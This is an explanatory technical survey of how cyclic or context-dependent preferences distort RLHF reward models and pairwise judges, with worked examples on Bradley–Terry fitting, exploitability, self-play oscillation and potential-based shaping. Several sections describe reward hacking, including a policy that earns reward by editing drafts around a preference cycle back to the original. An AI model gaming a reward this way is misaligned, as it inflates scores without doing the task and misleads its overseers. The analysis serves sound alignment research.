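# Intransitive and Incoherent Preferences in Reward Models, and How Trained Policies Exploit Them

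## How comparisons become rewards, and what incoherence means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it mostly for tasks where a program cannot check the answer, such as writing a good poem. People can usually tell which of two poems they prefer, and developers use thousands of these comparisons to build a numerical reward, which the model then learns to increase. The method assumes that the comparisons are consistent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and the order in which the answers appear should not change these preferences. Real comparisons sometimes break these rules, and then a model may be able to earn more reward without giving better answers.

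### From verdicts to a trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a standard three-stage recipe. First, developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions. Next, they collect comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model takes one prompt and one response and returns a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. At this stage the language model is usually called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

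The comparisons come in several formats. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course shows the eight-point scale that Anthropic's early annotators used, which had no midpoint and so forced them to lean one way. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two models, lets them declare a tie. Whatever the format, almost everyone reduces each comparison to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. The annotator can also be a language model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting one to choose between two answers to a question. A pairwise judge is an evaluator that is given both responses at once and returns a winner or the probability that one wins.

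To get from verdicts to scores, developers nearly always rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it puts the probability that A wins at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The log odds of A beating B (the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal the difference between their scores. Suppose A scores 2.2, B scores 1.1 and C scores 0. Then A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The first two probabilities determine the third, even if no one has compared A with C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of chatbot leaderboards, rightly treats this as a strong assumption about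 real votes.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 100 to every score doesn't change any predicted probability. A raw score is therefore not an absolute measure of quality, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out.

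A policy that does nothing except chase the score tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Reward hacking is the name for this: scores go up while performance on the real task does not, a problem that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists as still unsolved. The traditional brake is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives the quantity that training maximizes as

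$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy and π_ref the starting model. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy produces responses that are improbable under the starting model, and β sets its weight. The best policy under this objective takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e to the power r/β, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model gives two responses equal probability and one scores a point higher, the best policy favours that one by about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. Under a light penalty, even small errors in the scores can therefore determine what the policy writes.

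Some 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including GLM-5's and Kimi's, omit this penalty. Lambert links its shrinking role to rewards that a program can verify, which are much harder to over-optimize than a learned reward model. Another popular method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It still assumes Bradley–Terry, as Xing (2026) notes in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, so the difficulties described below also apply to it.

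### Cycles and context dependence

Preferences are intransitive, or contain a cycle, when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Rock–paper–scissors is the standard example. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) uses it to show a limit of the model, which cannot represent the cycle because no set of scores can put rock below paper, paper below scissors and scissors below rock. When verdicts vary, "beats" means "wins more than half the time".

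Another fault is context dependence, in which a verdict changes with something that should not matter, such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses or the presence of a third option. Suppose an annotator prefers response A to response B by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, but also gives a bonus of 1 to whichever response comes first. A wins 82% of the time when shown first and 38% when shown second, so the annotator's favourite changes with the order alone. The term "incoherence" covers both cycles and context dependence.

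Verdicts can violate the Bradley–Terry rule without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. The ranking is clear, but no three scores yield those percentages, because under the rule the first two imply that A beats C 90% of the time. According to Xing, scores can reproduce a set of log odds if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop. In this example they add up to 1.1. The part that no scores can reproduce is the cyclic component, which can be present even when there is no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if the scores only have to predict every winner, not the percentages, a cycle is the only obstacle.

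One source of cycles is pooling the preferences of people who disagree. If three annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each annotator is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues use this example, which dates back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, and get a pooled preference of 2/3 at each step of the cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, under a standard model of how individual rankings vary, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, provided there are at least three annotators. This result concerns the existence of at least one cycle in a large set of responses, so it doesn't establish how often any three responses form one.

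A single person who weighs several attributes can produce a cycle too. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagined an employer who hires the brighter applicant if the gap in IQ exceeds three points and otherwise the more experienced one. If three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126 and six, four and two years of experience, respectively, the first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on IQ. The rule is sensible if IQ scores are a little unreliable. An annotator who checks for factual errors first, and goes by style when the errors look about equal, follows the same rule.

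Uneven attention is a third source. Xing models each verdict's log odds as the true difference in quality, multiplied by how much attention the comparison got, plus a default lean towards one side. If annotators easily spot what separates B from C but barely notice what separates A from C, the log odds of A over B and B over C no longer sum to those of A over C. In this model, uneven attention alone cannot make the worse option more likely to win, because the multiplier is never negative. It creates a cyclic component, but an outright cycle also requires some default leanings.

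The last source is noise. If three responses are equally good and annotators decide each pair with a single random vote, the three votes form a cycle a quarter of the time.

Psychologists have argued for half a century about whether individuals have cyclic preferences or only seem to. Tversky built five gambles in which the prize shrank slightly as the chance of winning rose slightly. He screened 18 Harvard students for signs of the predicted pattern and had the eight who showed it choose between every pair 20 times. Six of the eight produced cycles, all in the predicted direction. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that a person can produce such data without ever holding cyclic preferences. In their example, a dissertation adviser choosing meeting places picks the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee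 shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. Her choices look irrational, but she always picks the place nearest to where she taught that day, and she teaches in three different buildings. This is Condorcet's arrangement with three days of the week in place of three voters. Regenwetter and his colleagues find that many of the data sets collected to demonstrate intransitivity fit a shifting mixture of consistent rankings.

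Later evidence partly favours Tversky's view again. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews four replications of the gambling experiment, in which Bayesian analyses found strong evidence against Regenwetter's mixture account for about a quarter of participants. Tversky designed the gambles to bring out cycles, so this figure is a poor guide to how often annotators contradict themselves when comparing chatbot answers.

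The dispute over what causes cycles hardly matters for fitting a reward model, since the same votes give the same scores whatever produced them. It matters a good deal when repairing the data. Discarding a cycle as an error makes sense if noise caused it, but if three groups of people want different things, the cycle is an accurate record of what they want.

### The money pump

In philosophy and economics, a standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that a trader can drain money from anyone who has them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a version set in 1955. A professor holds contract A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. He prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at 6,000, to A because it pays a lot more. He prefers contract B, an associate professorship at 5,500, to C because the title is better and the pay only a little lower. He prefers A to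 B for the same reason. The dean lets him swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, taking a 20-dollar bribe each time. The professor ends up with his original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can repeat the cycle. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent worse off for certain. A Dutch book is a close relative in which the trades are bets.

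The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who knows the whole series of offers can stop trading. The professor can work out where to stop by reasoning backwards from the last offer, when he would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A and less money, and he prefers C to that. So he takes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C, and he never pays for something he could have had for free.

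The replies change the offers so that refusing no longer protects the agent. In a version by Wlodek Rabinowicz, the trader makes three offers and repeats any that the agent turns down. Backward reasoning then leads the agent to accept all three. But this requires the agent to trust that it will choose rationally later even after it has chosen irrationally, which critics find hard to accept. Gustafsson avoids the problem with his Upfront Money Pump, which asks for the payment first. The agent holds A and may pay a small sum at once to keep it, which ends the game. If it declines, it may take B, which also ends the game. If it declines again, it chooses between C and A. Turning down every offer would keep A for free, but the agent foresees that it would take C over A at the last step and would therefore take B over C at the step before. Since it prefers A minus a small sum to B, it pays at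 the start.

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) presents a money pump that does not rely on backward reasoning. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and starts with a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla plus, say, a dollar, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. By her own preferences, she is better off accepting each offer, whatever she does about the other two. She therefore accepts all three and ends up with one pint of each flavour and a dollar less. Dougherty notes that the argument works only if her preference for one flavour over another does not depend on how much ice cream she already has, and if accepting one trade does not cause her to accept the next.

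Only part of this argument carries over directly to training. An evaluator in a training run owns no contracts and pays no bribes, so it loses no money, but it can still accept every step around a cycle. The foresight objection does little to resolve this problem, because a pairwise judge that receives one comparison at a time, with no record of earlier ones and no view of later ones, is in the same position as the professor who takes each offer as it comes.

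### One score or two inputs

Whether an evaluator's preferences can be cyclic depends on how it compares responses. A reward model gives each response one score, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. Its preferences at a fixed prompt therefore cannot be cyclic, even if its training data contained cycles. A pairwise judge takes two responses as input and can return any pattern of winners, including cycles. Munos and colleagues count this as a strength because the judge can represent people's preferences even when they are cyclic.

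In a reward model, incoherence therefore does its damage during fitting, when cyclic comparisons distort the scores. The fitted model always has a top-scoring response, and training will push a policy towards it whether or not it deserves the top score. The scores are also guaranteed to be free of cycles only while the prompt is fixed. Rewording the question can change a response's score, and a paraphrase of a response can outscore the original, so a reward model without cycles may still be context-dependent.

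A pairwise judge can preserve the cycle, and then there may be no best response for a policy to find. If C beats B, A beats C and B beats A, each two-thirds of the time, a policy that moves from B to C to A and back to B beats its previous version at every step but ends where it started.

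## What a single score does with cyclic comparisons

A reward model can be fitted to cyclic comparisons as usual, and its scores look like any others. But the scores can depend heavily on which pairs annotators happened to see, and they can rank the wrong response highest even when most annotators judged every pair correctly.

### When scores fit exactly

Write ℓ_AB for the log odds that A beats B, so that ℓ_BA is the same number with the opposite sign. Xing's necessary and sufficient condition for an exact fit is then

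$$\ell_{i_1 i_2} + \ell_{i_2 i_3} + \dots + \ell_{i_K i_1} = 0$$

around every loop of responses that annotators have compared. The result assumes that some chain of comparisons links every response to every other, and that no verdict is unanimous, since unanimity would make the log odds infinite.

If the log odds are differences of scores, they sum to zero around any loop. For example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. Conversely, if the log odds sum to zero around every loop, we can assign one response a score of zero and score any other response by adding up the log odds along a chain of comparisons between the two. Any two such chains give the same score because together they form a loop, which sums to zero. The scores are unique, apart from a constant added to all of them.

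The condition matters only where comparisons form a loop. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, some set of scores will perfectly fit any answers they give. A dataset with two responses per prompt has no loops within any prompt. Conflicts can then arise only because the reward model treats similar responses to different prompts alike.

A zero sum also does not show that the scores measure quality. If annotators give every concise answer the same bonus, the bonus cancels around each loop just as a real difference in quality does. The scores therefore include the bonus, and the check does not detect it.

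### The part that fitting throws away

When the condition fails, one can still split the log odds into a part that scores explain and a part that they cannot. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, developed this split for ranking things like films from incomplete ratings. Applied to log odds, it reads

$$\ell_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

where c is the cyclic component. Least squares picks the scores that leave c as small as possible, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. At that point the weighted leftovers for each response add up to zero, so raising or lowering its score would not improve the fit.

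Jiang and colleagues use the size of the leftover to judge how reliable the ranking is. If it is small, the ranking summarizes the data well, and if it is large, no ranking does. They add that the location of the cycles also matters. In their example, a crowd of gourmets may have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while almost everyone prefers the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them. That pattern would be awkward for training, because a policy that has learned to avoid bad answers has to choose among closely matched good ones, where the ranking is unreliable.

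Fitting a Bradley–Terry model does nearly the same thing as least squares. At the scores that make the votes most probable, every response i satisfies

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,\big[\sigma(\ell_{ij}) - \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big] = 0$$

where w_ij is the share of the data that compares i with j. The scores have to reproduce how many comparisons each response wins in total, but not which responses it beats. Xing shows that for log odds near zero, the solution matches the least-squares scores up to an error that shrinks with the cube of the log odds. To that approximation, the cyclic component leaves the win totals unchanged, so it leaves the scores unchanged too.

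### How sampling can pick the winner

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time (log odds of 1). These preferences are symmetrical, so they favour none of the three responses. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, and all three get the same score.

Now suppose that half the data compares A with B, and a quarter compares each of the other two pairs. Then two-thirds of A's comparisons are against B, which it usually beats, and two-thirds of B's are against A. The table shows what follows if training uses a KL weight of 0.1 and starts from a policy that gives all three responses equal probability.

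| Response | Comparisons won | Fitted score | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 0.19 | 85% |
| C | 50% | 0.00 | 13% |
| B | 42% | −0.19 | 2% |

A has the highest score only because of how the pairs were sampled. If half the data had compared B with C instead, B would have the highest score, and if half had compared C with A, C would. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would only estimate the same scores more precisely. The trained policy answers A 85% of the time, although C beats A in 73% of comparisons, and a rival that always answered C would beat the policy in 69%. A heavier KL penalty, with a weight of 1, would reduce A's share of the policy's answers to 40%.

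The scores are less accurate still when the dataset omits a pair. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers three groups of annotators whose rankings form Condorcet's cycle. If the dataset lacks the comparison between A and C, the reward model ranks A first, and without a KL penalty the policy always answers A. Omitting another pair can favour B or C instead. If each preference in the cycle has log odds of 1, omitting the comparison between A and C would give A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and −1. These scores fit the recorded votes perfectly but predict that A beats C 88% of the time, when A actually loses to C 73% of the time.

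Sampling proportions are rarely neutral, because developers often draw the responses from the model they are training. If they drew new pairs from the policy in the table, about 85% of the pairs with two different responses would compare A with C. A reward model fitted to those pairs would rank C first.

### How much information is lost

Xing also gives a formula for what the scores leave out. For log odds near zero, the information lost per comparison, even with the best possible scores, is about

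$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, c_{ij}^2$$

measured in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true win probabilities and those that the scores predict, the same kind of quantity as the KL penalty. Because the cyclic component enters as a square, doubling it quadruples the loss.

In the example above, the formula gives a loss of 0.16 bits per comparison, while the exact loss is 0.14. Predicting 50% for every pair would lose 0.16 bits, so the fitted scores recover only about a tenth of the information in the votes. The formula is reasonably accurate here even though a log odds of 1 is not close to zero, and in Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes it came within about ten percent of the measured loss. However, the formula gives an average loss, which can be small even when the scores are wrong about which response is best.

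### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Xing constructs such a mistake with three responses whose true qualities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Annotators barely notice what makes A better than the other two, but the difference between B and C is obvious to them. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, so there is no cycle. But the log odds around the loop add up to 2, so no scores can fit them exactly. With equal sampling, the best fit gives B about 1.11, A about 0.98 and C zero. B scores highest because its frequent wins over C raise its overall win rate to 64%, compared with 60% for A. With the same starting policy and KL weight as before, training would give B a probability of about 77% and A about 23%.

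When preferences are weak and sampling is equal, B scores higher than A once the log odds of B over C exceed those of A over C plus twice those of A over B. The mistake therefore requires annotators to be much more sensitive to some differences than to others. In Xing's numbers, they are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. That may be realistic when one answer is visibly broken and another contains an error that few people would catch.

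An experiment that Xing reanalyses gives some evidence that sensitivity varies. In it, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant's choices responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive participant's. This supports the premise only indirectly, because the experiment tested perception and the variation was between people rather than between pairs.

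A more elaborate model of the annotators would not solve the problem by itself. Xing proves that any set of quality scores can reproduce the votes exactly, given suitable default leanings for each pair. An even split could mean that two answers are equally good, or that nobody saw the difference. Telling these apart requires assumptions or another kind of data, such as response times. In the bar experiment, a single choice gave 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, and the response time gave 0.035.

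When attention is low, it also takes more votes to tell which of two responses is better. Keeping the chance of error to at most 5% requires at least four votes if attention times the difference in quality is 1, and more than 320 if it is 0.1. These lower bounds assume no default leaning.

Disagreement among annotators can have the same effect as uneven attention. In an example from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, two annotators rank three responses A-B-C and three rank them C-A-B. C beats each rival by three votes to two, but A beats B by five to zero, so A gets seven votes out of ten and C gets six. A reward model fitted to equally sampled pairs puts A first. This is less clearly an error than in Xing's example, where A was better by construction. Three of the five annotators like C best, but the other two like it least, and a voting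 rule that adds up these votes would sensibly choose A.

### Cycles as responses multiply

These examples leave open how often real majorities form cycles. The earlier result from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, that a cycle becomes almost certain as responses multiply, depends on several assumptions. In its model, each of m annotators, with m at least three, has a strict ranking of all n responses. Each ranking comes independently from the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight and an annotator fills the ranking from the top down, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, then

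$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where the constants depend on the number of annotators and the range of the weights.

In the simplest case, three annotators rank the responses at random. Any three responses then form a cycle with probability 1/18, or about 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate, independent trios, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses, it is over 99%. Unequal weights lower each trio's chance of forming a cycle, but that chance cannot fall to zero if the weights stay within fixed limits, so enough trios will produce a cycle.

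The main weakness in applying this theorem to reward models is that its cycles come from sampling error. The theorem assumes the Luce model, in which an annotator ranks i above j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where λ_i and λ_j are the weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores equal to the logarithms of the weights, so a reward model can represent the assumed population perfectly. Cycles appear because a small panel is an imperfect sample of that population. With three responses weighted 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three annotators produces a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 less than once in a thousand. If the weights are equal, cycles persist in large panels, but the majorities become so narrow that they matter little. The theorem shows that a reward model cannot reproduce every majority verdict of a small, fixed panel, but not that the wider population has cyclic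 preferences, which would require lasting disagreement of the kind in Condorcet's example.

Requiring strict rankings also matters, because an annotator who sees no difference between two paraphrases must still rank one above the other, and the model assigns that order at random. As the number of responses grows within a fixed range of weights, more of them are nearly tied, and a small panel's majority preferences among them are nearly random. Many of the predicted cycles would disappear if annotators could declare a tie.

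The assumption that all annotators follow the same model is less of a weakness. The same work proves that the chance that some response beats all the others also falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. The chance still falls towards zero if a minority of the panel, such as one annotator in five, ranks the responses in any way, provided that those rankings are independent of the others. When there are no ties and no response beats all the others, there must be a cycle. The absence of a response that beats all the others matters more for training than the existence of a cycle somewhere, since a cycle among poor responses would not stop a policy from finding a best one.

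### Which responses count as distinct

The theorem treats every response as a separate candidate. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, reply that a reward model does not. It first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that. Two responses with the same representation must get the same score, so the representation limits how many responses count as distinct. (They describe the theorem as concerning a growing number of annotators, but it is the responses that multiply.)

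Dong and colleagues split the reward model's avoidable loss into embedding loss, which comes from merging responses that people treat differently, and agreement cost, which comes from cyclic preferences among the responses that remain distinct. In their example, three responses beat each other in a circle two-thirds of the time. A representation that keeps only one feature merges two of the responses, so that pair must be scored as a tie. With both features, all three stay distinct, and the log odds around the loop add up to about 2.1. Dong and colleagues conclude that richer representations reduce embedding loss but increase agreement cost. In tests on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the two parts moved in these directions, and the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

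The split is correct, but it does not show that a richer representation makes the best achievable fit worse. In the three-response example, the best fit gives all three responses the same score under either representation, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and the total loss is identical. More generally, a richer representation that only adds detail still allows any scores that were available before, so the best possible fit cannot get worse. An intermediate optimum must then have another cause, such as too little data or scores that training did not fully optimize.

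Merging responses can even create cycles. Take nine responses that all annotators rank from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and suppose that the representation merges them into three groups: 2, 4 and 9 in the first, 1, 6 and 8 in the second, and 3, 5 and 7 in the third. When responses are drawn at random from each group, the first group beats the second five times in nine, the second beats the third five times in nine, and the third beats the first five times in nine. The reward model's comparisons then form a cycle, even though the annotators agree completely. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that cycles need not become steadily more frequent as representations become richer, since their proof covers only a lower bound on the frequency. A coarse representation can therefore hide real cycles from a reward model or introduce cycles that no annotator's preferences contain.

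## How a policy can gain from an incoherent evaluator

A policy gains from an incoherent evaluator when its reward or win rate rises even though its answers are no better. It can do this by beating one particular opponent, by beating its own earlier versions in turn as it moves around a preference cycle, or by choosing whichever wording of an answer scores highest. It can also collect rewards for a series of edits that leads back to the first draft, which is the only one of these methods that comes close to a money pump.

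### Exploitability

A win rate against one opponent says little about how a policy would do against others. Exploitability measures the worst case. It is the highest win rate that any challenger can reach against the policy, minus one half:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here P(π′ ≻ π) is the probability that a response from the challenger π′ beats a response from π. Exploitability is never negative, because a challenger can copy the policy and win half the time. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) calls a policy with zero exploitability a von Neumann winner.

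In the cycle from the previous section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time. A policy that always answers A has an exploitability of 0.23, since a challenger that always answers C wins 73% of comparisons. A policy that always answers B, or always answers C, is just as exploitable. A policy that gives each response a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that always gave the top-scoring response would also have an exploitability of zero.

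Definitions differ in scale. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) counts the challenger's wins minus its losses, which gives values twice those of the formula above, and admits only challengers within a fixed KL distance of the starting model. The "optimality gap" in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) is on the same scale as the formula.

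Despite its name, exploitability describes how beatable a policy is, not how easily it can exploit the evaluator. It also depends on whose preferences decide the winner, so a policy that no challenger can beat when an AI judges may still lose badly when people do. Exploitability is also hard to measure. Colaço Carr and colleagues estimate it by training a challenger, but a better challenger might exist. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) make a similar point in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*: a game-playing program that seems to lose to all the others may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

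### A fixed opponent

The simplest way to train with a pairwise judge is to choose one opponent and reward the policy for beating it. *R2-Write* (2026), a method for training models on open-ended writing, includes a reward of 1 if a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) generalizes this approach. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) formulates IPO as maximizing the win rate against a fixed competitor, minus the usual KL penalty. The formula for the best policy is the same as with a reward model, except that each response's win rate against the competitor replaces its score.

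If the opponent in the 73% cycle always answers B, then A wins 73% of the time, B 50% and C 27%. With a KL weight of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy answers A about 90% of the time and beats its opponent in 71% of comparisons. A developer could truthfully report that 71%, but a challenger that always answers C would beat the policy in 69% of comparisons. Training would have favoured B if the opponent had always answered C, and C if it had always answered A. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the choice of opponent does not affect which policy is best when results depend only on a difference in ratings, as they do under Bradley–Terry.

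Training against a fixed opponent can favor the wrong response even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose response S beats a reference answer R 80% of the time, response G beats R 70% of the time, and G beats S 70% of the time. S might fix R's most obvious flaw but get other things wrong. G beats both alternatives, yet with the same KL weight and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained against R gives S 71% of the time and G only 26%.

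*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) proves that no fixed mix of opponents prevents this mistake for every set of preferences. It also shows that a condition called strong transitivity rules the mistake out. Under this condition, if G ranks above S and S above R, then G must beat R at least as often as G beats S and at least as often as S beats R. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy the condition, but the preferences here violate it because G beats R less often than S does.

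A better mix of opponents can put G first. If half the opponents answered G and half answered R, G would win 60% of its comparisons and S would win 55%. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable mix exists whenever one response beats all the others. Finding that mix requires some idea of which responses are good, and the policy in training is an obvious source of good opponents.

### A moving opponent

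Replacing the opponent during training also helps the policy keep improving. Once a policy wins almost every comparison, further improvement hardly changes its win rate, so it has little left to learn from. Self-play avoids this problem by making each new version of the policy the opponent for the next. It has worked very well in chess and Go, but Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats earlier versions.

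In the 73% cycle, this assumption fails within three rounds. Suppose the policy starts by always answering A, and each round of training finds the best reply to the previous version. The policy switches to C, then to B, then back to A. Each new version beats the previous one 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds of the three wins would add up to about 3, which predicts that the latest version beats the original 95% of the time. But the two versions are identical, so the true figure is 50%. Exploitability stays at 0.23 throughout.

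Real training takes smaller steps and includes a KL penalty, so it may not go around the cycle. Chen and colleagues analyse repeated IPO on three responses, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + a. With equal starting probabilities, the equal mixture of the three responses is a resting point, but an unstable one if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

Here β is the KL weight, so it is the inverse of the β in their paper. λ is the share of sampled responses that come from the latest policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. α determines which model the KL penalty pulls towards, which is always the original model when α is 0 and the latest version of the policy when α is 1.

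For 73% preferences, a is 0.23. If all sampled responses come from the latest policy and the KL penalty is always measured against the original model, the equal mixture is unstable when the KL weight is below about 0.13. A policy that starts near it then keeps oscillating. Another theorem guarantees that the policy settles down if the weight is above about 0.2. Mixing in older data also helps stabilize training. With a KL weight of 0.1, the equal mixture is unstable when all the responses come from the latest policy, but stable when half do.

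If the penalty is measured against the latest version of the policy, however, α is 1 and the equal mixture is unstable at any KL weight. A heavier penalty only shortens each step. Developers who regularly reset the reference model to the current policy therefore lose the protection a KL penalty might seem to offer.

Chen and colleagues also simulated this process on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses, they picked one attribute at random and turned the difference in ratings into a win probability. In the 118 resulting sets of preferences with cycles, policies oscillated more, on average, as α rose or the KL weight fell, though the amount varied a lot between sets. In the 4,924 strongly transitive sets, the same changes pushed policies towards giving the top response almost every time. Because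 the cycles come from switching attributes between pairs, the simulation cannot show how often annotators' own preferences would cause oscillation.

### Revision loops

Some systems let a model revise its answer several times and reward each revision. Suppose the reward for an edit is the judge's probability that the new draft beats the previous one, minus one half. Suppose also that the judge prefers draft A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. Editing A into C, C into B, and B back into A then earns 0.1 per edit. After nine edits, the policy has earned 0.9 and returned the first draft unchanged. A single edit that improves the draft, so that the judge prefers the new version 95% of the time, earns 0.45. Training on the total reward can therefore teach a policy to cycle through the same drafts instead of improving them.

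Rewarding differences in score would prevent this. If the reward for each edit is the new draft's score minus the old draft's, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up, and the total is the last draft's score minus the first's. The total for a loop is zero because it ends on the draft it started from.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, put this idea on a general footing. Developers often add extra rewards to guide a learning program towards a distant goal, which is known as reward shaping. Ng and his colleagues considered extra rewards of the form

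$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state s to state s′. The potential Φ gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted rewards along a path are added up, every potential cancels except the first and the last. In a task that never ends, discounting makes the last one vanish. The first depends only on where the program starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environments.

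A well-known failure had shown the need for such a rule. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a simple version in lecture slides on the work of Ng and his colleagues. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and every move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of 1, and the rider can repeat them forever. If the bonus comes from a potential, the step back also subtracts 3, and the two steps total −2, the same as without any bonus.

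In a revision task, drafts are the states and edits are the moves. A judge with cyclic preferences rewards every edit around a loop of drafts. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, treat potential-based rewards as the gradient of a potential, as in physics, and prove that these are the only rewards whose total over an endless path depends only on the starting point. In a closely related decomposition, Jiang and colleagues split comparisons into scores, which correspond to the potential, and a cyclic component, which a policy can collect as reward by going around the loop.

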